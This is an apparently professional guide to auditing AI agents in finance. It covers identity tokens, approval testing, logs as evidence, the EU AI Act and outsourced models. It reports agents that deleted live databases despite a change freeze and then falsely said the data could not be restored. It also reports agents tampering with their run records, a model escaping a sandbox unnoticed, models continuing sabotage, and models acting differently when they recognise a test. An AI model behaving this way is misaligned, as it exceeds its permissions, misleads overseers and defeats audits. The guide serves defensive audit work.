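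A safer rule is to allow an action only if the agent and the person using it are both permitted to take it. The clerk could then use the agent only to view invoices, and the director could use it to pay up to 10,000 euros. To apply this rule, the system has to identify both the agent and the person. One method uses a token, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. The token can record the agent, the person it acts for, the permitted actions and an expiry time.

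There is no settled standard for AI agents' identities yet. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the proposed project would adapt existing identity and access management to agents. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* describes the project as a demonstration with commercially available products that would lead to a practical guide.

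The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST has since published a summary of them. It now takes comments continuously as it releases material, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST staff have also started a series of posts on the subject, including Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

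Guidance on tokens is further along. In September, NIST (2026) completed guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. Jadhav (2026) reported in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that the guidelines cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens, including those for APIs.

Companies are also building products, such as Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines software controls on running agents with optional monitoring in hardware, according to Jadhav (2026), in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*. Large organisations may have no common system to connect such products to. In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the official Doug Cossa said that the US government still lacked a unified way for its agencies to establish an agent's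 identity.

A bank may know which agent sent a payment without knowing whether anyone allowed the agent to send it. *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026) describes this gap between identity and authority, which several industry bodies are trying to close. Until there is a standard to test against, an auditor can sample payments made by agents and ask the company to show which agent made each one, whom the agent acted for and which permission allowed it.

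### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. After nine days the agent deleted the application's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and a similar number of company profiles, by SaaStr's count. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent also wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it manually (Fortune, 2025).

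The agent did not have to get around any access control because development work and the live application used the same database. SaaStr says it had never suspected this. An ordinary access audit would have found it quickly, since auditors routinely ask who can alter live data from a development environment and would have seen the same database address in the settings of both.

It is much less likely that anyone would have carried out such an audit in time. Auditors usually plan access audits around established systems and often do them once a year, so they would not have scheduled one for a nine-day-old experiment. A short check before real data first goes into a new application would suit this kind of project better. Replit responded by separating the two databases automatically, and according to its current documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database.

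The freeze was a second weakness, because it existed only as an instruction to the agent. SaaStr says Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, and doubts that the planning-only mode Replit promised afterwards would do so. An auditor can test whether a freeze is enforced by attempting a harmless change with the agent's credentials during the freeze.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database with a single request that took nine seconds, according to PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

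The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. When a credential did not work there, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It searched for a token that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. Someone at PocketOS had created that token for adding and removing web domains, but it also allowed deleting live data. The project's written rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless a user asked for them.

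The backups also seemed to be gone, so PocketOS restarted from a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from its customers, who had no record of the bookings. Railway later recovered the data, as both companies confirmed to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

The two companies disagree about whether Railway let customers restrict a token. Crane wrote that it did not. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists tokens for a whole account, a single workspace or a single project, and says project tokens can be restricted to one environment. PocketOS's token had the widest scope, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the choice clear.

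A token restricted to staging would have prevented the deletion. But none of these three types is restricted to one kind of action, such as managing domains. If the domains belonged to the live application, even the narrowest suitable token might have allowed the agent to delete the live volume. (Railway also offers more detailed permissions for outside applications that act on a user's behalf.)

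An ordinary access audit would have found the problem if the auditor had listed every token with its purpose and scope. This token was meant for managing domains but gave access to the whole account, which violates least privilege whether a person or an agent uses it. An audit that reviewed only user accounts would have missed it.

A review of the permissions PocketOS had given the agent would probably have missed it too, because nobody had given the agent this token. Pironti (2026), in *Five Key Considerations for Securing Agentic AI*, treats the incident as a warning about agents with privileged access, but this agent had such access only because it could read a file on a developer's computer. An auditor should therefore use the agent's own account to search for stored credentials, then find out what each one allows. Few access audits include this step for employees, who would probably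 not use a colleague's token to delete a database if they found one.

The deletion was immediate because Railway's API lacked the 48-hour undo period that customers had when they deleted a volume on its website. This gap was public knowledge. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee answered in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the API documentation describes such deletions as permanent. An access audit would not normally cover this gap, but a recovery test would, since the auditor deletes a test volume through the API and asks the company to restore it. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

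### Relying on the agent or redoing its work

Crane wants services to require confirmation of destructive actions in a form that an agent cannot complete. This rules out some of the usual methods, because an agent can type the name of the volume being deleted as easily as a person can, and one that can read the developer's email can also click a confirmation link. A prompt on a phone that the agent cannot access would be better.

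*Addressing Control Gaps in Agentic AI Governance* (Kale, 2026) lists human approval before high-impact actions among the controls that organisations using agents are likely to have. But an auditor who confirms that an approval step exists still knows little about what the approver does.

According to COSO, a company relies on an AI system when management depends on its output as part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting works. In COSO's example, an AI system matches accounting entries to supporting documents, and management approves them after looking only at the system's output. The company does not rely on the system if it only suggests matches and the person responsible redoes the matching, for all items or a sample, and documents the review.

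A payment of 14,000 euros by the invoice agent needs a manager's approval. The company is relying on the agent if the manager clicks "approve" after reading only the agent's summary, "matches order and receipt", instead of opening the order and receipt and comparing them with the invoice. The payment record shows the same name and approval in both cases.

When a company relies on AI, COSO expects it to document the instructions, configuration and model version, explain how it samples the output and resolves exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support the control. COSO expects less when a person redoes the AI's work. BDO adds that general controls matter much more when the company relies on the AI.

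The distinction is less clear when a manager redoes only a sample. In COSO's example, this counts as not relying on the agent, but if the manager redoes one payment in 20, the other 19 still depend on it. An auditor should accept the lower standard of evidence only if the sample is large enough to estimate how often the agent is wrong.

The approver also has to be the right person. COSO describes an internal audit department whose AI system assigned work papers to reviewers by expertise. The system sent a control-testing project to a junior employee because of a wrong label, and the department added a second check for high-risk work. An agent that chooses its own approver weakens the separation of duties, even if it picks the wrong person by mistake, so the auditor should compare the actual approvers with a list that the agent cannot edit.

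### Testing whether approval is real

Suppose 400 of the company's invoices each year exceed 10,000 euros and go to a manager. Hsu and colleagues suggest several signs of whether such approvals are substantive, including how long the manager takes and how often the manager edits or rejects what the agent proposes. Each of these can mislead:

| Measure | Sign of routine approval | Possible innocent explanation |
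|---|---|---|
| Time taken | Half the approvals take less than eight seconds | The manager checked the documents earlier, outside the system |
| Documents opened | The manager rarely opens the order or the receipt | The manager uses paper copies |
| Edits | None all year | The screen offers only "approve" and "reject" |
| Rejections | Three in 400 | The agent made only three mistakes |

To interpret the manager's times, the auditor can do a few of the comparisons and time them. If each takes two minutes, the manager cannot have done one in eight seconds. A long time is weaker evidence, because the manager may have left the screen open while doing something else.

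The auditor can learn little from the rejection rate without knowing how often the agent was wrong. Suppose the auditor independently checks all 400 proposed payments and finds 20 errors, including the three that the manager rejected. The manager caught 15 percent of the errors, and the other 17 wrong payments went out with the manager's approval.

Hsu and colleagues also describe a more direct test, in which the company plants false proposals among the agent's real ones and counts how many the reviewing manager catches. Someone else writes the false proposals and keeps a list of them. The software intercepts each one, so no money leaves the company even if the manager approves it. Many companies test their staff with fake phishing emails in much the same way.

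The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones. Almost anyone will notice an invoice for 840,000 euros instead of 84,000. If the agent's usual mistake is to accept a surcharge that nobody agreed to, most planted errors should be of that kind.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of the manager's catch rate. If the manager catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the observed rate is 70 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the manager catches at least 95 percent of errors, the company would need to plant 59 errors and the manager would have to catch them all. The figure of 59 comes from the same formula that gives the size of an audit sample.

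Planting that many errors among 400 genuine proposals would distort the result, because the manager would see about three planted errors for every real one and would probably become more careful than usual. The company can plant fewer errors, spread them over the year and combine the results of several managers, as long as it also reviews each manager's misses separately.

### When approval becomes routine

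People are poor at watching a system that is nearly always right. Hsu and colleagues cite decades of automation research in which human supervisors become slow and disengaged and tend to approve by reflex. This research includes studies of drivers who have to take over from an automated car. A company cannot tell from it how many wrong invoices its own manager will catch, so it has to measure this itself.

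A more accurate agent can weaken the approval step, even though it makes fewer errors overall. If the agent gets 5 percent of the year's 400 large invoices wrong, the manager has 20 chances to find an error. If a new model cuts the rate to 0.5 percent, the manager has only two, and may approve payments for six months without seeing a reason to reject one.

Routine approval also means that the agent has more autonomy than the company's documents show. Hsu and colleagues would classify an agent by its approval records rather than its settings. If a person is supposed to approve every important action but the records show consistently reflexive approval, Hsu and colleagues place the agent one level higher on their autonomy scale. At that level, the agent handles the whole task and turns to a person only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

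The invoice agent is authorised to pay up to 10,000 euros by itself. If a manager approves every larger payment within a few seconds, the agent's real limit is the manager's own approval limit. If the 400 large invoices average 15,000 euros, the agent in effect decides on another 6 million euros a year. The auditor should assess the risk using the real limit, and should treat the approval step as a control that exists but does not operate effectively.

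The company can redesign the approval step to make it hard to approve without looking. Hsu and colleagues suggest forcing the reviewer to engage when a particular hazard arises, and showing which resource the action will affect. In the PocketOS case, the agent's request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits beginning "3d2c42fb", and a developer asked to approve it could easily have taken it for a staging volume. A request that read "Delete the live customer database" would have been much harder to approve by reflex.

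For large invoices, the screen could hide the agent's figures until the manager has typed in the quantity from the warehouse receipt and the price from the order. The manager then has to redo part of the match. At three minutes each, 400 approvals would take 20 hours a year, which the company can easily spare. The same procedure for all 40,000 invoices would take 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person.

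This also reduces the protection the company gains from lowering the agent's payment limit. Suppose a limit of 1,000 euros would send the manager 3,000 invoices a year instead of 400, and the agent is wrong on 5 percent of them. If the manager still catches 70 percent of the 150 errors, 45 get through. If the extra work reduces the catch rate to 15 percent, about 128 get through. The company should therefore repeat the planted-error test after it changes the limit.

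## Logs, explanations and behaviour under test as evidence

Suppose an auditor asks the invoice agent why it paid a haulier 8,240 euros on an order for 8,000. The agent answers that the buyer accepted a 3 percent fuel surcharge by email on 4 May. That may be true, but under AS 2201 auditors cannot rely on this kind of evidence, called inquiry, alone.

### Why asking is not enough

When an auditor asks a clerk how the three-way match works, the clerk usually describes how it is supposed to work. Clerks may not know about their own mistakes and may want to hide the ones they know about. Observation, inspection and re-performance rank higher as evidence than asking the clerk because they depend less on the clerk's word.

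Watching a clerk match ten invoices shows that the clerk can do it, but ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, warns that being observed may affect how people carry out a procedure. Inspecting initialled invoices from the whole year avoids this problem, although a clerk can initial an invoice without reading it. Re-performing the match gives the auditor a result that does not depend on the clerk.

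Under the PCAOB's AS 1105, evidence is more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, or if the auditor obtains it directly. If the company produced the information, the auditor has to test its accuracy and completeness, or the controls over them.

An auditor can easily mistake inquiry for inspection with an agent, because the agent answers in writing. A log line that reads "Goods receipt checked, quantities agree" is only the agent's own account, since the model wrote it. Such an account can be wrong, as it was when the Replit agent wrote that the deleted data could not be restored. A line showing that the warehouse system returned receipt 5512 for 16 pallets at 10:42, however, records an event.

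Asking the model months later is even less useful. A clerk may remember the haulier, but the model has no memory of the run in May, so in December it can only generate an answer from the notes and logs the software sends it.

### What the record of a payment has to contain

To reconstruct the haulier's payment without asking the agent, the auditor needs to know what went into the model, what came out and what the company's systems did as a result.

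| Part of the record | For the haulier's payment | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The invoice and the emails the agent opened | Whether the buyer agreed to the surcharge |
| Instructions | The exact text in force that day | Whether company policy allowed agreed surcharges |
| Memory | The note about the haulier's fuel charges | Whether an old note could have influenced the payment |
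| Model | The dated version and its settings | Which tests of the agent apply to this payment |
| Tool calls | Requests to look up the order and release 8,240 euros | Whether the agent looked up the receipt before paying |
| Results | The order, the receipt and the bank's confirmation | Whether the agent had the right figures |
| Approvals and permissions | The agent's account and its 10,000-euro limit | Whether the agent had authority to pay |

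Each log entry also needs a time and the run number used in the ledger, so that the auditor can compare the log with the ledger. If the ledger contains 40,000 payments by the agent and the log contains only 39,200 runs that ended in a payment, 800 payments are missing from the log.

The software around the model should write the log, rather than the model itself. Storage is rarely a good reason to leave anything out. At 200 kilobytes per run, a year's 40,000 runs take up eight gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Privacy is a more serious concern. Invoices and emails contain personal data, so the company has to limit who can read the logs and how long it keeps them.

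Many companies fall well short of this. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, list weak logging among the organisational obstacles to auditing AI, along with developers who see documentation as slow and optional. Default settings can also leave gaps. OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for tracing what programs do, has separate fields for the model a program requested and the model that answered, which helps an auditor spot a substitution. But its conventions for generative AI have made it optional to record the text of prompts and answers. A company that never switched this on may have a record of when its agent called the model but not of what the model received or produced.

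### Why a replay may give a different result

An auditor can try re-performance by running the agent again on the same invoice. If the agent now refuses to pay, that does not show that the record is false. The model's output can vary between runs, and its supplier may have changed or withdrawn the model since May. The data may also have changed, for example because the buyer has left and IT has deleted the mailbox.

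A replay on the live systems could also pay the haulier twice. The auditor therefore has to give the agent the saved tool results, which works only if the agent makes the same requests as before. If it requests a delivery note that it did not open in May, there is no saved result to give it.

Several replays can still show whether the agent typically pays such invoices or paid this one partly by luck. But the auditor has to read the buyer's email to find out whether the company owed the surcharge.

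### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act requires logs to show at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. It does not say which fields an ordinary log must contain.

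Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years.

The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for a yearly audit. A company that kept logs only that long could delete the record of a January payment in July, long before the auditor finished testing the year. If the auditor signs the opinion the following March, the company needs to keep the January logs for about 15 months, or longer if accounting law treats them as part of the payment records. The Act sets its minimum for high-risk systems. An agent that only pays invoices would not normally count as one, so its owner could use the rule only as a model.

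ISO and IEC have drafted a more detailed standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. Until a company adopts a standard like this, its auditor can use a list like the one in the table and check a few payments against it early in the year, while there is time to fix any gaps.

### Who could have altered the record

A log is weak evidence if the agent can edit it. OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to tamper with their own run records, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AI monitoring.

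Ghanem and Al-Bander's *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* grades evidence from 0 to 3 according to who could have altered it without detection.

| Grade | Kind of record | Who could still falsify it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | The agent, and anyone with access to the account |
| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | The company operating the agent, its host or the provider |
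| 2 | Signed entries whose combined hash an outside party has witnessed | A provider that fabricates an entry before signing it |
| 3 | Entries produced in attested execution | Someone who has compromised the protected hardware |

At grade 2, software signs each entry, combines the hashes of all the entries into one and gives that hash to an outside party. The outside party never has to see the invoices. If an administrator later changes "8,240 euros" to "8,000 euros", the entries no longer produce the hash that the outside party holds.

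This does not help if an entry was false from the start. At grade 3, the agent therefore runs in a protected area of a processor, and the processor issues a signed report of the code running there. The auditor compares this report with the published fingerprint of the approved code and checks that the key used to sign the log belongs to that code.

An audit's evidence gets the grade of the weakest record the opinion depends on. If the auditor has grade 3 records of every tool call but accepts the agent's unsupported statement that the buyer agreed to the surcharge, the evidence as a whole gets grade 0.

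Few invoice agents will need grade 3. Auditors already rely on ordinary system logs, which are roughly grade 1, when general controls keep administrators from editing them. A company can make an agent's logs harder to alter by immediately copying each entry to a system that neither the agent nor the accounts-payable staff can change. To check the amount paid, the auditor can also use the bank's statement, which neither the agent nor the staff control.

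### When an unaltered record is incomplete

Ghanem and Al-Bander stress that a record can be genuine but incomplete. They cite measurements by a company that checks public web addresses and stores a hash of each page. The company observed 3,413 addresses 4,734 times and excluded 82 of them because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 of these cases, its software stopped reading at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the software's limit. A hash of such a page is correct and anyone can verify it, but it covers only the beginning of the page.

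A crude completeness check may not catch this kind of problem. Comparing page lengths, for example, would have missed 294 of the 298 pages whose hash changed between observations, because their length stayed the same.

The invoice agent's log could have a similar gap if the software saved only the first 50 lines of each email thread and the buyer refused the surcharge on line 60. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to include a declaration of scope that states whether the recording finished, what population it came from, and what it excludes and why. For the agent's log, the declaration might be "all payments from 1 January to 31 December, except 120 runs on 9 March, when the logging server was down". Without a declaration, the auditor can draw conclusions only about what the record covers.

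A reviewer can miss something even with a complete log. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening. In one experiment described by 凤凰网科技, AISI had models try to break out of a sandbox, an isolated test environment, while a monitoring program checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models.

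The model refused to try in 64 percent of runs. The 45 percent excludes those runs, so about 16 percent of all runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. If a company uses software to review its agent's logs, the auditor should plant known violations and count how many the software finds.

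### Whether an auditor needs to know why

Verma and colleagues describe opaque models as one of the main technical obstacles to auditing AI, but they distinguish auditability from explainability. With good enough documentation, data and logs, an auditor can judge whether a system met a standard even if nobody can explain its inner workings.

An auditor can find most of what they would want to know about the haulier's payment in the record. The email of 4 May shows that the buyer agreed to the surcharge, and the instructions show that company policy allowed agreed surcharges. The auditor does not need to know what happened inside the model between reading the email and requesting the payment, and auditors have never had the equivalent information about a clerk.

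The AI Act does not require it either. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions the right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A company can provide both from its records.

The cause matters more when a payment was wrong, because it determines which other invoices the auditor should recheck. Suppose the buyer never agreed, and the agent paid because the haulier's email contained the sentence "as agreed with your purchasing team". The auditor can test this by running the invoice ten times with the sentence and ten times without it. If the agent pays nine times with it and once without it, the sentence influenced the decision, whatever explanation the agent gives. The auditor would then pull every payment that followed a similar email.

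### Stated reasoning and actual causes

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a log may contain pages of it. Researchers can test whether this text includes the real cause of an answer by introducing a cause themselves. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had chosen a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

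Both models are now old, but newer ones can do more without writing anything down. 凤凰网科技 reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out specified content when AISI told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models leave things out without being told to.

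A model's reasoning sometimes contradicts its actions. In another AISI study, researchers placed Claude models partway through work in which earlier steps had begun to sabotage safety research. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7 percent of cases, and in most of those its reasoning did not match its output, according to Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*. The other models continued it in 0 to 4 percent of cases.

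An agent's final report can be unreliable too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that it could cheat on. In some runs, the numbers in the model's description of its solution differed slightly from those in its code, and the difference significantly changed what the solution did. At first peralice believed the descriptions and suspected that the grading software was faulty. The auditor of an invoice agent should therefore compare the agent's summaries with its tool calls.

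Researchers are also trying to examine models' internal activity directly. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions, and that its internal activity showed awareness that these actions were transgressive. Tools that read a model's internal activity are in use but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

An agent's reasoning is still worth keeping, mainly because it sometimes reveals a fault. If the log contains "the buyer has not agreed, but paying will close the case", the auditor has found a problem that the payment record alone might not show. When OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their run records, they were open about it in their reasoning. Reasoning with no sign of a fault is much weaker evidence, because it may omit what mattered.

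### How an employee's explanation compares

People do not reliably report their own reasons either. In an experiment published in 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and 12 percent the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced their choice.

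Audit standards therefore treat a clerk's explanation as inquiry too, though it has some advantages over an agent's. The clerk was present and may remember a phone call that left no record. The auditor can question the buyer separately and see whether the two accounts agree. Most clerks also have a good reason to tell the truth, because they could lose their job for lying to an auditor.

The auditor can easily have an agent decide the same case 20 times with one fact changed each time, something the auditor cannot do with the clerk. This makes the agent's explanation less important. The auditor can also ask for the explanation 20 times. If 12 answers cite the buyer's email and 8 cite the note about fuel charges, the auditor should not rely much on any of them.

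### Testing a system that can recognise the test

An auditor who tests a control assumes that it works the same way when nobody is testing it. This is usually safe for the coded matching rule, but the Volkswagen case showed that ordinary software can break the assumption. Software in the company's diesel cars detected the official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and switched on the full emission controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed the discrepancy, which researchers at West Virginia University found by measuring emissions while driving on ordinary roads.

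Volkswagen's engineers had to write code to detect emissions tests, but an AI model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it to. Models learn from large amounts of text, some of which describes AI tests, and can detect details that look artificial.

Three results from late 2026 concern the same underlying model, which Anthropic offers as Claude Mythos 5.2 and, with stricter safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). They measure different things:

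| Result | What the researchers counted | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: 96% | Runs in which Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation | Whether it acted differently as a result |
| Anthropic: 43% | Transcripts in which signs of test recognition inside Mythos 5.2 were linked to a choice it made | Whether the choice was better or worse than it would otherwise have been |
| peralice: 34% without a notice, 7% with one | Runs in which Fable 5.2 cheated, without and with a line stating that the task measured behaviour | Whether the effect extends beyond one artificial task |

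The 96 percent figure, reported by 凤凰网科技, is how often the model considered that it might be under test in one evaluation before release. It does not show how well the model can tell tests from real work. To judge that, researchers would also need to know how often the model has the same thought during real work. If it also had the thought in 96 percent of genuine tasks, it could not tell the two apart at all. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) therefore examine both how readily models distinguish tests from real use and how well they can do it in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*.

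According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's own investigations found Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 to be the most aware of their situation among its recent models. Anthropic acknowledges that test recognition affects its confidence in a model's safety. The 43 percent figure comes from Anthropic's automated audits, in which an AI investigator examined the model's internal activity and a second AI model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that test recognition was connected to a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were 36, 35 and 32 percent.

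cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much test recognition changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because the choice could be as harmless as adding a remark that the scenario looks artificial. The true rate of test recognition could also be higher than the measured one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists this possibility among the limitations of its assessment.

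Of the three, only peralice measures a change in behaviour. Adding a line to the prompt to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating from 34 to 7 percent. The same line cut cheating by the previous model, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. But peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and chose the line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier tests.

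Telling an agent that it is being monitored can also change the evidence it produces. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was present.

None of these experiments involved paying invoices. An agent that matches clean invoices has little opportunity to cheat, so test recognition probably affects those results less than results on surcharges or suspicious emails. An agent that recognises a test might check a surcharge more carefully, or it might comply with a fraudulent request because the supplier is obviously invented.

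### Production records, realistic cases and surprise

Auditors have long dealt with people who prepare for an audit. The PCAOB's AS 2301 requires auditors to include some unpredictability in their procedures, for example by testing small accounts they would normally skip, changing the timing or visiting a site unannounced. A surprise cash count works because the cashier has no time to replace missing money. An agent can recognise a test without advance notice if the test case looks like one, so surprise helps only if the case is also realistic.

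The best evidence is a random sample of the payments the agent made in its normal work. Even if the agent considered in its reasoning whether some of them were tests, those payments are the behaviour the auditor wants to know about. But production records cover only what has happened, so if no fraudster wrote to the company this year, they do not show how the agent would respond to one.

For situations like that, the auditor has to construct cases, and should start from real invoices. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises developers to use realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal a test. A supplier called Test Ltd with no earlier orders is an obvious sign of a test, as is a mailbox that contains only the three emails needed for the case. A past invoice with one changed detail, such as a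 surcharge the buyer never accepted, is much harder to recognise as a test.

The auditor can also place such invoices in the live queue without telling the accounts-payable staff. As with the false proposals used to test managers, software has to intercept the payments. The finance director has to authorise the test, and someone has to reverse the ledger entries afterwards. That person should also remove any notes the agent saved about the false invoices, because they may affect how it treats genuine ones.

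Comparing open tests with disguised ones can show whether the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose the auditor runs 150 surcharge cases in an obvious test environment and 150 similar ones in the live queue. If the agent gets 3 wrong in the test environment and 13 in the queue, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2 percent of the time. The auditor should then check that the two sets of cases were equally difficult and, if they were, use the error rate from the queue instead of the one from the open test.

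In a version that takes less work, the auditor copies peralice's experiment by running the same invoices with and without the line "This is an audit test". If the results differ, the agent's behaviour depends on whether it has been told about the test. If they match, the agent may be unaffected by tests, or it may have recognised the test both times.

Some actions are too dangerous to test in live use. To find out whether an agent would change a supplier's bank details at a fraudster's request, an auditor has to use a test environment, where the agent may recognise the test and refuse. If the agent's account has no permission to edit bank details, the accounting system rejects the change whether or not the agent recognises the test, and the auditor can verify that directly.

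## Independent auditors and outside suppliers

The auditor can directly inspect the company's payment system and the agent's permissions, but not the model, which runs on a supplier's servers. Auditors already have a routine for systems they cannot inspect themselves, because companies have outsourced parts of their accounting for decades.

### How auditors handle outsourced systems

A payroll provider with 5,000 customers hires one auditor to examine its controls, because it cannot let 5,000 auditors inspect its systems every year. The customers' auditors read the resulting service auditor's report, and paragraphs B17 to B27 of AS 2201 govern how far they can rely on it.

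If an outside service is part of the company's information system for financial reporting, the auditor has to treat the supplier's activities as part of the company's internal control. The PCAOB lists three ways to get evidence about them: reading a service auditor's report, testing the company's checks on the supplier's work, or testing controls at the supplier.

A report counts as evidence that controls operated effectively only if it contains tests of the controls, the results and the service auditor's opinion. Accountants call this a Type 2 report. A Type 1 report covers only the design of the controls on a single date. The customer's auditor also checks whether the report covers the period and services the company needs, and asks about the service auditor's reputation, competence and independence.

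Many reports assume that customers carry out certain controls themselves. A payroll provider may calculate tax correctly and still pay the wrong wages if a customer sends it the wrong hours. The report therefore lists complementary controls, such as having a manager approve the hours, and the auditor has to check that the customer applies them.

Reports also go out of date. If significant time has passed since the tests, the auditor asks management whether anything has changed at the supplier, such as its staff, its contracts or the data it sends. The longer the gap and the more important the service, the more evidence the auditor needs. To get it, the auditor can contact the supplier through the company, ask for a service auditor to do more tests, or visit the supplier.

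### An invoice agent on a rented model

A model that decides whether to pay an invoice takes part in processing transactions, so an auditor can reasonably apply these rules to its supplier. The comparison with payroll shows where they fit badly:

| What the auditor looks for | Payroll provider | Model supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that relate to the company's accounts | Whether the provider deducts the right tax | Usually whether customers' data are secure |
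| Controls the company has to add | Approving hours, checking monthly totals | Protecting access keys, checking the agent's decisions |
| Changes since the report | The provider normally announces new tax tables | The supplier may alter the model without notice |
| Tests at the supplier | Possible, if expensive | Unrealistic for most customers |

This leaves the company's own checks on the agent as the main source of evidence. The PCAOB's examples of such checks are re-performing selected items and reconciling the supplier's output with source documents. For the invoice agent, the company can run the coded rule over every payment and have a clerk investigate a sample of surcharges. The company has to do this itself because the auditor's tests are not part of the company's internal control. The auditor then tests whether the company performs these checks.

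The company would need these checks even if the supplier published an excellent report. A model supplier cannot know whether one of the company's buyers agreed to a fuel surcharge on 4 May, so no service auditor could test that decision for the company.

If the company buys a ready-made agent, it may depend on three suppliers: the software vendor, the model supplier and the cloud host. The vendor's report may leave out the other two suppliers' controls. The vendor's auditor would then have tested the software around the model but not the model itself, and the company's auditor would also need the other suppliers' reports.

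### What model suppliers' reports cover

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) defines two main kinds of service auditor's report. A SOC 1 report covers controls that matter to customers' financial reporting. A SOC 2 report covers security and, if the supplier chooses, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. Processing integrity means that a system processes data completely, accurately and on time.

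OpenAI's latest SOC 2 Type 2 report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*. It deals with security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, but not processing integrity. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows that the report includes the API, through which the invoice agent would call the model. Anthropic lists SOC 2 Type I and Type II reports among its credentials, but doesn't say which categories they cover. It also has a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI, but this doesn't cover whether Claude reads invoices correctly.

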